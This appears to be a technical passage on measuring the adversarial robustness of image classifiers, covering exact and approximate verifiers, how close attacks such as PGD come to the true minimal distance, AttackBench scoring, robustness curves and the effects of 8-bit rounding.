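For a radius of 0.08, a complete verifier checks the cases with the ReLU off and on, without using the gradient at the starting point. With the ReLU off, the gap is $0.3 - \delta$, which is at least 0.22. With the ReLU on, it is $0.4 + 4\delta$, which is at least 0.08. Both values are positive, so no adversarial example exists within 0.08. At a radius of 0.12, the gap with the ReLU on falls to −0.08 at $\delta = -0.12$, which is an adversarial example.

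An incomplete verifier can use interval arithmetic, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as the method requiring the least computation. It bounds each term separately. For a radius $\varepsilon \geq 0.02$, the term $0.3 - \delta$ is at least $0.3 - \varepsilon$, and the ReLU term subtracts at most $5(\varepsilon - 0.02)$. The gap is therefore at least $0.4 - 6\varepsilon$, which certifies radii up to about 0.067. This is less than 0.1 because the bound combines one term's worst value, at $\delta = \varepsilon$, with the other's, at $\delta = -\varepsilon$, and no single perturbation can equal both.

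With $k$ ReLUs there can be $2^k$ cases, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a ReLU's input $z$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Its output $y$ satisfies

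$$y \ge z, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

When $a = 0$, the second and third constraints force $y$ to be 0. When $a = 1$, the first and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$. The program also includes the linear layers, the l-infinity ball, the pixel box and the condition that a wrong label has the highest score. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists certifies that there is no adversarial example within the radius.

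The solver works by *branch and bound*. It first lets each $a$ take fractional values, which leaves a linear program. If even this looser problem has no solution, that is the certificate. Otherwise the solver picks one ReLU, sets its $a$ to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and repeats the test on both.

Tight bounds $l$ and $u$ save much of this work. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the ReLU cannot change state within the ball and needs no $a$. One network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 48,064 ReLUs, but on average only 312 of them could change state around a given image.

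The same program can minimise the norm directly, without a binary search. The objective is linear for l-infinity but quadratic for l2, so l2 needs a different type of solver.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, instead uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver extends the simplex method for linear programming to ReLUs. It lets a candidate solution violate some ReLU conditions, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs aren't enough.

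### Binary search with a verifier

In a search with PGD, only the upper end of the bracket is a proven bound on $r^*$, whereas with an incomplete verifier, only the lower end is. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the largest certified radius of a transformer, starting from the interval $[0, 0.01]$. A radius that the verifier certifies becomes the lower end, and a radius that it fails to certify becomes the upper end. The search returns the lower end, which is a valid lower bound on $r^*$ but can never exceed 0.01, even if the network is more robust than that.

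A complete verifier proves both ends of the bracket, up to the solver's numerical precision. If an adversarial example exists within one radius, it also exists within every larger radius, so the search cannot discard the interval that contains $r^*$, and the width of the bracket measures the remaining uncertainty.

Treating a timeout as an answer breaks this guarantee, because a timeout proves nothing about the radius. Neither end of the search interval should move after one. Timeouts also tend to come late in a binary search, when the radius being tested is close to the distance of the decision boundary. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests verifiers on networks with polynomial activations, using problems whose answer is known to be "robust". It places a boundary point 0.02 from the input and tests a slightly smaller radius. The closer that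 radius is to 0.02, the smaller the gap between the tested region and the boundary point, which leaves the verifier less room for error.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. In their version of the problem, one is given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, and must decide whether some input satisfies them all. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists.

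An attack is a special case of this problem, and Marro and Lombardi (2023) showed in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is no easier. For inputs of fixed size and precision, such as digital images, they proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has a differently labelled input within an l-infinity radius $\varepsilon$ of $x$. They extended the result to the other norms, including l2. The complementary problem, proving that no such input exists, is coNP-complete.

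Settling for an approximation does not always help. An algorithm with approximation ratio $\alpha$ would certify a radius $r$ with the guarantee that $r \le r^* \le \alpha r$. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues, proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of

$$(1 - o(1)) \ln n$$

for l1 robustness verification of ReLU networks with $n$ neurons. Here $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2, although an asymptotic theorem sets no exact limit for any one size. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the same ratio is out of reach even for algorithms that run in time $2^{o(n^c)}$, for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1. The theorem covers only the l1 norm, so it doesn't rule out good approximations for l-infinity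 or l2.

These results all concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi's proof, for example, uses networks built to compute Boolean formulas, and the problem may be much easier for a trained image classifier. An attack may therefore come close to $r^*$ on every network used in practice, but how close it comes must be measured experimentally.

### Attacks against exact distances

Carlini, Katz and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained a network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units on MNIST, once normally and once adversarially. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and then a binary search with Reluplex. The search started from the attack's distance and stopped once its lower and upper bounds were less than 0.001 apart.

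| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Exact mean distance | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Normal | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the third row because so few searches finished. The averages also hide some large errors. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, so the attack overestimated it by roughly 43% to 67%.

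These errors were often large for several target labels on the same image. In the most extreme cases, the gradient first led away from the nearest adversarial example, as it does in the one-ReLU example. Taking random steps before the attack did not help much. A small step towards the exact solution did help, but it requires already knowing that solution. More restarts might therefore do little to reduce the largest errors.

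The finished searches were a biased sample. On the normally trained network, the attack's mean l-infinity distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, which implies a mean of about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. The comparison therefore mainly covers labels whose boundaries are close, and the attack's error on the others is unknown.

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, but only in the l-infinity norm. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three architectures and three training methods per dataset. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. For each image, they took the smallest perturbation found by any of seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and compared it with the exact distance computed by MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier.

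The attacks' mean distance was 4.09% above the exact mean on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. The two distances differed by less than 1/255, one 8-bit step, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. Faster attack settings gave similar overestimates, 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. These settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer, whereas the main experiment, with the exact solver, used about 45,000 core-hours.

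These gaps are smaller than the 11.6% that Carlini and colleagues found, probably partly because of the study's design. With seven attacks, one can succeed where another fails. The attacks were also untargeted, so a poor result for a distant class did not affect the estimate as long as the attack found the nearest one. As in the earlier study, the hardest cases are missing. On average, Marro and Lombardi excluded 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples because the solver had not found the exact distance.

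### What PGD misses at a fixed radius

Tjeng and colleagues instead measured PGD by counting the MNIST test images that have an adversarial example within a given l-infinity radius. The table shows networks for which the verifier settled every image. The error rates include images that the network misclassifies without perturbation. The last column, calculated from the reported rates, excludes these images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that PGD missed.

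| Network | Radius | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ReLUs, adversarial training | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| 4,804 ReLUs, certified training | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 4,804 ReLUs, certified training | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 4,804 ReLUs, certified training | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 4,804 ReLUs, certified training | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

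*Certified training* minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while adversarial training minimises the loss an attack finds. The comparison predates Auto-PGD and AutoAttack, which might have missed fewer images.

How much a 43% miss rate affects a binary search depends on where the misses occur. Tjeng and colleagues sorted vulnerable images by their exact distance and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was far below the radius, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the radius. This supports the earlier suggestion that misses concentrate at radii just above $r^*$, where they raise a search's estimate only slightly.

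Missed adversarial examples can distort robust accuracy at one radius more than a set of estimated distances. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network so that many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the radius used for evaluation. PGD would miss many of these examples, and the network would appear robust. The estimated distances would be less affected, since each might be only a few per cent too high.

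### When only bounds are available

For networks beyond the reach of a complete verifier, the alternative is to compare an attack with an incomplete one. Salman and colleagues took their lower bounds from linear relaxations, for the same ten images per dataset as their PGD search. A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU's two-piece graph with the triangle around it:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

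If $z$ can range from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows any $y$ between 0 and 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0. Later layers receive these impossible values as inputs, and the errors can build up.

On MNIST, the PGD upper bound was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound for normally and adversarially trained networks. For networks with certified training, it was less than 1.5 times the lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately, and it improved only slightly on a fast approximate version.

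If PGD gives 0.15 and the certificate gives 0.05, $r^*$ could be anywhere between them, so we can't tell from the ratio of 3 which bound is loose. In the one-ReLU example, the attack's 0.3 is 4.5 times the 0.067 from interval arithmetic, and most of the gap comes from the attack's overestimate. Marro and Lombardi decided against using bounds because both can be arbitrarily far from the exact distance.

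Salman and colleagues' other experiment gives some indication, since it adds results from the complete verifier. It measures error rates on the MNIST test set at fixed radii, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units:

| Training | Radius | Error found by PGD | Error according to the complete verifier | Error not ruled out by the tightest relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% |
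| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% |

On the adversarially trained network, the relaxation overstates the error by at least 27 points. PGD understates it by between 0.4 and 18.5 points, a wide range because the verifier reached its one-hour limit on many images. On the network with certified training at a radius of 0.3, PGD is off by 2.6 points and the relaxation by only 0.3, so the certified bound isn't always the looser one.

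But the certificate can be very loose for normally trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared exact targeted distances with the lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers on 100 MNIST images, using networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. For l-infinity, the best certified lower bound was less than half the exact distance.

### Which networks a complete verifier can handle

The number of units in a network is a poor predictor of whether verification will finish. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 8/255, the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But certified training had left few of the network's ReLUs able to change state, and the network misclassified 73% of the unperturbed images. Salman and colleagues tested a normally trained MNIST network with only 200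 hidden units. At a radius of 0.05, with an hour per image, they could only narrow its error to between 53% and 94%.

Recent verifiers are faster, but they still work mostly on small images and small radii. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, with a 45-second limit on each query about how parts of a network behave around an input. About 1% of the queries timed out on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on a traffic-sign dataset and 5% on TaxiNet, a model for guiding aircraft on the ground.

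Verification under l-infinity and l2 also gets harder as the radius grows, because more ReLUs can change state. *FocusBranch* (2026) shows a similar trend when verifying networks against changes to a limited number of pixels, whatever the size of each change. It settled 99.8% of the cases with three pixels and 86.6% of those with five, mostly within a limit of 30 minutes, though these figures don't apply to l-infinity or l2.

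*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) comes close to searching for exact distances. For each image, it searches l-infinity radii between 0 and 16/255 with a branch-and-bound verifier, raising the radius when the verifier proves robustness and lowering it when the verifier finds a counterexample. The search was meant to pick 690 suitably difficult test problems for five image classifiers, not to report the distances.

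Exact distances are therefore realistic for small image classifiers, and for networks of around 100,000 units if their training favours verification.

### From small networks to large ones

On small networks without gradient masking, a good set of attacks comes within a few per cent of the exact distance on average. There is some reason to expect similar results on larger networks, since the gap did not grow from MNIST (784 coordinates per image) to CIFAR-10 (3,072) and stayed small across three architectures and three training methods.

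A modern network such as ResNet-18, however, has about 11 million parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Marro and Lombardi's largest network. None of their CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of unperturbed images correctly. A larger network can have a more complicated decision boundary, with more places where the gradient leads away from the nearest adversarial example. An error of 2% to 5% is therefore a plausible guess for an ordinary large network under several strong attacks, but it can't be used as an error bar.

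The errors measured in the three comparisons aren't a plausible guess for a network with an unusual defence, because none of the comparisons included a defence that masks gradients, which can make an attack's error far larger. Marro and Lombardi say that their results may not hold for other defended models. They found that exact distances were almost a linear function of the attacks' distances, so a fitted line could correct the overestimates. But fitting the line requires exact distances from the same kind of network, and these aren't available for a large model.

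A more useful option is to test the defence on a small network. Carlini and colleagues did this for adversarial training, using the 35 searches that finished on both of their networks. The mean exact l-infinity distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, and the attack's mean estimate rose from 0.042 to 0.18, so the attack measured the roughly fourfold improvement correctly. The exact distance fell for seven of the 35. They argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset would probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure, but that success on a small network doesn't guarantee success at a larger scale.

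An evaluator can test the attack the same way, by running the planned PGD search on the small network and comparing its results with exact distances. If the search is far off there, there is little reason to trust its estimates for the large model. For ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the evaluator doesn't need to run a verifier, because Marro and Lombardi have published their exact adversarial examples, together with those from the attacks, as a dataset called UG100.

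## Comparing attacks and models by the distances found

A search for the smallest perturbation produces one distance per input, the norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation it found. From these distances an evaluator can plot a robustness-perturbation curve. For $N$ inputs with distances $d_1, \dots, d_N$, the robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\},$$

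where # counts the inputs. No distance is smaller than the input's robustness radius, so the plotted curve can lie above the true curve but never below it.

### A curve from five distances

Suppose an attack on five images gives l-infinity distances of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 for the first four and finds no adversarial example for the fifth.

| Radius | Images still classified correctly | Robust accuracy |
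|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |
| from 0.01 to just below 0.03 | 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| from 0.03 to just below 0.06 | 4, 5 | 40% |
| 0.06 and above | 5 | 20% |

Image 1 has distance 0 because the model misclassifies it without any perturbation. Including such images at distance 0 makes the curve start at the model's accuracy on unperturbed images. Leaving them out would start every curve at 100%, and a model that classifies few images correctly could look very robust.

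Image 5's distance counts as infinite, so the image is treated as robust at every radius. If the search never went beyond a radius of 0.1, the curve should stop there, because nobody has tested larger radii. If the search covered the whole pixel box and the curve still levels off above zero, the attack is probably broken.

The median distance is 0.03, the radius at which the curve falls below 50%. It doesn't depend on the unknown distance of image 5, and an evaluator can report it whenever the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. The mean requires a distance for every image. Averaging only the four known distances gives 0.025, but a stronger attack that also found an example for image 5, at 0.2, would look weaker because its mean would be 0.06. An evaluator should also state whether the median includes misclassified images, since leaving out image 1 would raise it to 0.045.

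### Scoring an attack against a pool

*AttackBench* compares attacks by their whole curves. For each input it takes the smallest distance that any attack in a pool found, and these distances give a best curve. An attack's score depends on the area between its own curve and the best one. Suppose a pool contains the attack from the example, A, and one other, B:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
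|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5 | none | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the radius at which the best curve reaches zero, here 0.10, and let $A_a$ and $A_{\text{best}}$ be the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve up to $\varepsilon_0$. The score, which AttackBench calls *optimality*, is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

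The area for an attack that finds no adversarial perturbations is $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$, so such an attack scores 0%. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%.

The area is the average distance over all images, with each distance capped at $\varepsilon_0$. This gives 0.040 for A, 0.044 for B and 0.038 for the best curve. Since $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is 0.08, A scores 95% and B scores 86%.

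A wins even though it failed on image 5. The failure doesn't lower A's score, because the cap gives A the same 0.10 that B achieved. The hardest image also sets the scale for the others. If B's distance for image 5 were 0.5 instead of 0.10, A would score 99.3% and B 97.9%, although B's distance for image 2 would still be twice the best one. An attack can therefore score in the high nineties despite large errors on individual images.

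### AttackBench's design and rankings

AttackBench tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six libraries and from the attacks' original code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including undefended networks, adversarially trained ones and one that uses k-Winners-Take-All. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the model counted the queries and kept the smallest adversarial perturbation found, even if the attack returned a larger one. Once an attack had used up its queries, the wrapper returned correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could finish without making further progress.

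Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD ran inside a binary search over radii, similar to the one described earlier. The search's ten runs shared the 2,000 queries, which left about 100 steps per run. For l-infinity, the search started at 1/255. If an image's robustness radius is 10/255, the first five runs bracket it between 8/255 and 16/255, and the other five narrow the bracket to a quarter of an 8-bit step.

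The three highest average scores on CIFAR-10 were:

| Rank | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN, 92.9% | targeted APGD, 97.6% |
| 2 | APGD, 92.9% | APGD, 97.5% |
| 3 | targeted APGD, 92.2% | basic iterative method, 94.6% |

PGD came fourth for l-infinity, so the top four were all fixed-budget attacks run inside a search, ahead of every attack designed to find minimum norms. On ImageNet, targeted APGD again led for l-infinity with 99.2%, followed by the minimum-norm attacks PDPGD and FMN. DDN led for l2 on both datasets.

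These rankings are good evidence that a search over radii can compete with adaptive attacks given the same number of queries, though the search may take longer. For l2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD had the same score, but APGD took about two and a half times as long despite using fewer queries.

The choice of library mattered as much as the choice of attack. For l-infinity on CIFAR-10, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of APGD scored 77.5%, 20 points below the best version. The Toolbox version makes five random starts by default instead of one. *AttackBench* attributes an even larger gap under l1 to these restarts, which used up the queries before the search reached smaller radii. An evaluator who adds restarts therefore needs to leave enough queries to narrow the bracket.

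On ImageNet, APGD's original code scored 39.1% for l-infinity, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. By default, the original uses the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. This may not fully explain the gap, since the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10, where their losses also differed. Of the six libraries, only AdvLib had fixed-budget attacks that accepted a separate radius for each input, which a batched binary search needs.

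### Ensembles in Adversarial Frontiers

Different attacks find the smallest perturbation on different images, so no single attack in AttackBench matched, on average, the curve made from the smallest distance any attack found for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues therefore built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that keep the smallest distance for each image. They used 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm.

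A greedy procedure chose the ensembles using 17 of the models. At each stage, it gave more queries to whichever attack would raise the average score most per added query. For each norm, it produced three ensembles, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before. The largest l-infinity ensemble uses 8,700 of its 12,000 queries for random restarts and only 100 for targeted runs. The largest l2 ensemble uses 4,000 for restarts and 4,700 for targeted runs.

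Scionis and colleagues then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the other 13 models:

| Comparison at 12,000 queries | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Models on which the ensemble's curve score matched or beat AutoAttack's | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Average curve score, ensemble | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| Average curve score, AutoAttack | 97.14% | 99.23% |
| Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard radius | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

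The curve comparison is approximate because AutoAttack reports only whether it succeeded at a given radius. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then flattens out, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is; where the curve bends the other way, the effect is reversed. This interpolation error matters little for the 2.4-point gap under l2 but could account for some of the 0.3-point gap under l-infinity.

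At the standard radii, the ensembles lowered l2 robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, while AutoAttack was better for l-infinity by 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000. AutoAttack also needed fewer queries at a single radius. Because it stops once an attack succeeds, it averaged between 192 and 6,691 queries per image for l-infinity, depending on the model. But running it at ten radii to draw a curve can take far more than 12,000 queries on a robust model.

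A score near 100% means that an ensemble came close to the smallest distances found by the attacks in the pool. It doesn't measure how far those distances are from $r^*$, which only an exact method can establish. If every attack in the pool missed the same nearby adversarial example, the score would not change. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

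### Rankings that change with the radius

A model that is more robust than another at one radius may be less robust at a larger one. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten radii. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

One of the CIFAR-10 models, trained only against l-infinity perturbations, kept 71.1% accuracy at the standard l2 radius of 0.5. Another, trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations together, kept 58.9%. At larger radii the second model was more accurate, which could not have been predicted from the accuracies at 0.5 alone.

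However, the number of places a model moves in the ranking probably exaggerates the practical difference. When several models have similar accuracies, as most do at very small or very large radii, a few images can move one of them several places. The pool also includes models trained for other norms, whose l2 curves naturally have different shapes. Under l-infinity, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the standard radius.

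Models were also ranked by the area under their curves, as a share of the area for an imaginary model whose distance on each image is the largest in the pool. Rankings change even more between norms. The CIFAR-10 model that came first for l-infinity was 16th of 20 for l2.

Evaluators can also use curves to save work when comparing a new model with an established one. Extra queries can only lower a curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the old model's after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new model without running more queries on it. A stronger attack on the old model could still change the result, since its curve is an upper bound too.

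### Whole curves or one agreed radius

Liang and colleagues argue that robust accuracy at one radius is a poor measure of robustness. They found no rigorous reason for the usual choices of radius, such as 0.03 for l-infinity. The justification given for the radii in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, is that perturbations within them should leave the true label unchanged, but the same reasoning would support other values. Unlike a single accuracy figure, distances also show which images are easiest to attack.

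An agreed radius is still useful because many published results use it, so a new model can be compared with older ones without re-evaluating them. The radius can also represent a definite limit on an attacker. Testing at a single radius takes less computation, as AutoAttack's query counts show, and lets the evaluator concentrate on finding adversarial examples at the radius that matters.

Summarising a curve by its area still involves a choice, because the area gives every radius the same weight, including radii that an attacker might never be able to use. Suppose that every image has a distance of 0.04 under one model, while under a second model half the images have a distance of 0.01 and half 0.08. The second model has the higher average distance, 0.045, and therefore the larger area. But at a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, the first model keeps 100% accuracy and the second only 50%.

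The most useful report would therefore show the whole curve and mark the agreed radius on it. A fixed-budget attack can also improve the curve. If AutoAttack finds a smaller adversarial perturbation for an image than the minimum-norm attacks did, the norm of that perturbation replaces the distance they found.

### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Saving an attacked image in 8-bit form rounds each value to a multiple of 1/255, so an ordinary image file may not be able to store the adversarial image found at distance $r^*$, even if $r^*$ is exact. The smallest distance among adversarial images that can be saved is therefore at least $r^*$, and under l-infinity it is also at least 1/255.

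Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, analysed how rounding affects a perturbation. When a sign step changes every pixel value by the same amount, rounding removes the change if it is less than half an 8-bit step and enlarges it to a full step if it is between half a step and one step.

For l2, they modelled the perturbation as a random vector of fixed length. In images of 299 × 299 pixels, rounding shortens this vector on average when its mean squared change per coordinate, measured in 8-bit steps, is below 0.08, which corresponds to an l2 norm of about 0.57 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. In this model, rounding a perturbation of norm 0.3 would leave only about 190 of the 268,203 coordinates different from the original and reduce the norm to about 0.05.

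Real adversarial perturbations can survive rounding better than this. Liang and colleagues describe l2 perturbations as having a few large changes among many small ones, and the large ones survive. On CIFAR-10, whose images are small, a perturbation of norm 0.2 changes a coordinate by nearly one 8-bit step on average, so rounding mostly adds noise and lengthens the perturbation by about 5%. The problem is therefore most serious for large images and for models with small robustness radii. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) gives ResNet-18 as an example of a network so vulnerable that rounding partly destroys the tiny perturbations that fool it.

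Papers often report distances without this rounding step. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that many papers measure rounded images, but some don't say whether they do. Bonnet and colleagues found that 22 of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from recent computer-vision conferences produced outputs that were not valid digital images.

Attackers can often restore attacks that rounding undoes. Carlini and Wagner report that their search over single pixel changes always restored the attack, and they counted successes only after rounding. Bonnet and colleagues let each pixel round either up or down, using the classifier's gradient to keep the wrong label while adding little distortion. *DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient to choose the rounding direction, then adjusts the most influential 20% of pixels by one step.

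An evaluator interested in attacks delivered as image files should round the attacked image, classify it again and report the norm of the rounded perturbation. If rounding restores the original label, the continuous distance is still a valid upper bound on $r^*$, but it doesn't show that an attack through a file would succeed at that size.

### Different norms, image sizes and visibility

Distances under different norms are not on a common scale. Nor are distances under the same norm when the images have different sizes, as Liang and colleagues show with median distances that FAB found on small samples from two datasets:

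| Dataset | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.5 | 0.90 | 0.0245 |
| ImageNet-100 | 400.6 | 6.81 | 0.028 |

The l2 median is 7.6 times larger on ImageNet-100, but this doesn't mean the ImageNet model is 7.6 times as robust. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every coordinate by the same amount would therefore give an l2 norm seven times as large and an l1 norm 49 times as large, but the same l-infinity norm.

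For a single image and model, the exact smallest l2 distance can't be below the exact smallest l-infinity distance, because the l2 norm of any perturbation is at least its l-infinity norm. Measuring every perturbation under both norms is also worthwhile, because an example from an l-infinity attack may improve the l2 estimate.

None of these norms reliably predicts what a person will notice. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives an l2 norm of 1.66, and turning one white pixel black gives 1.73, yet a person may miss the brightening and easily see a black dot on a white background. The l-infinity norm distinguishes these two changes, at 0.03 and 1, but it is the same for an even brightening and speckled noise of the same strength.

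Some researchers replace the norm with a *perceptual distance*, which compares the features that a trained neural network computes for the two images. Choosing a radius is difficult for this distance too. Liang and colleagues examined a published attack with a perceptual radius of 0.5 and found smaller adversarial perturbations for each of 85 ImageNet-100 images, most of them much smaller. When they used an l1 attack of radius 1,200 on a model trained against perceptual attacks, its accuracy fell to 0%. Because the perceptual distance is based on a network's features, not human judgements, a small value doesn't prove that a viewer would miss the change.
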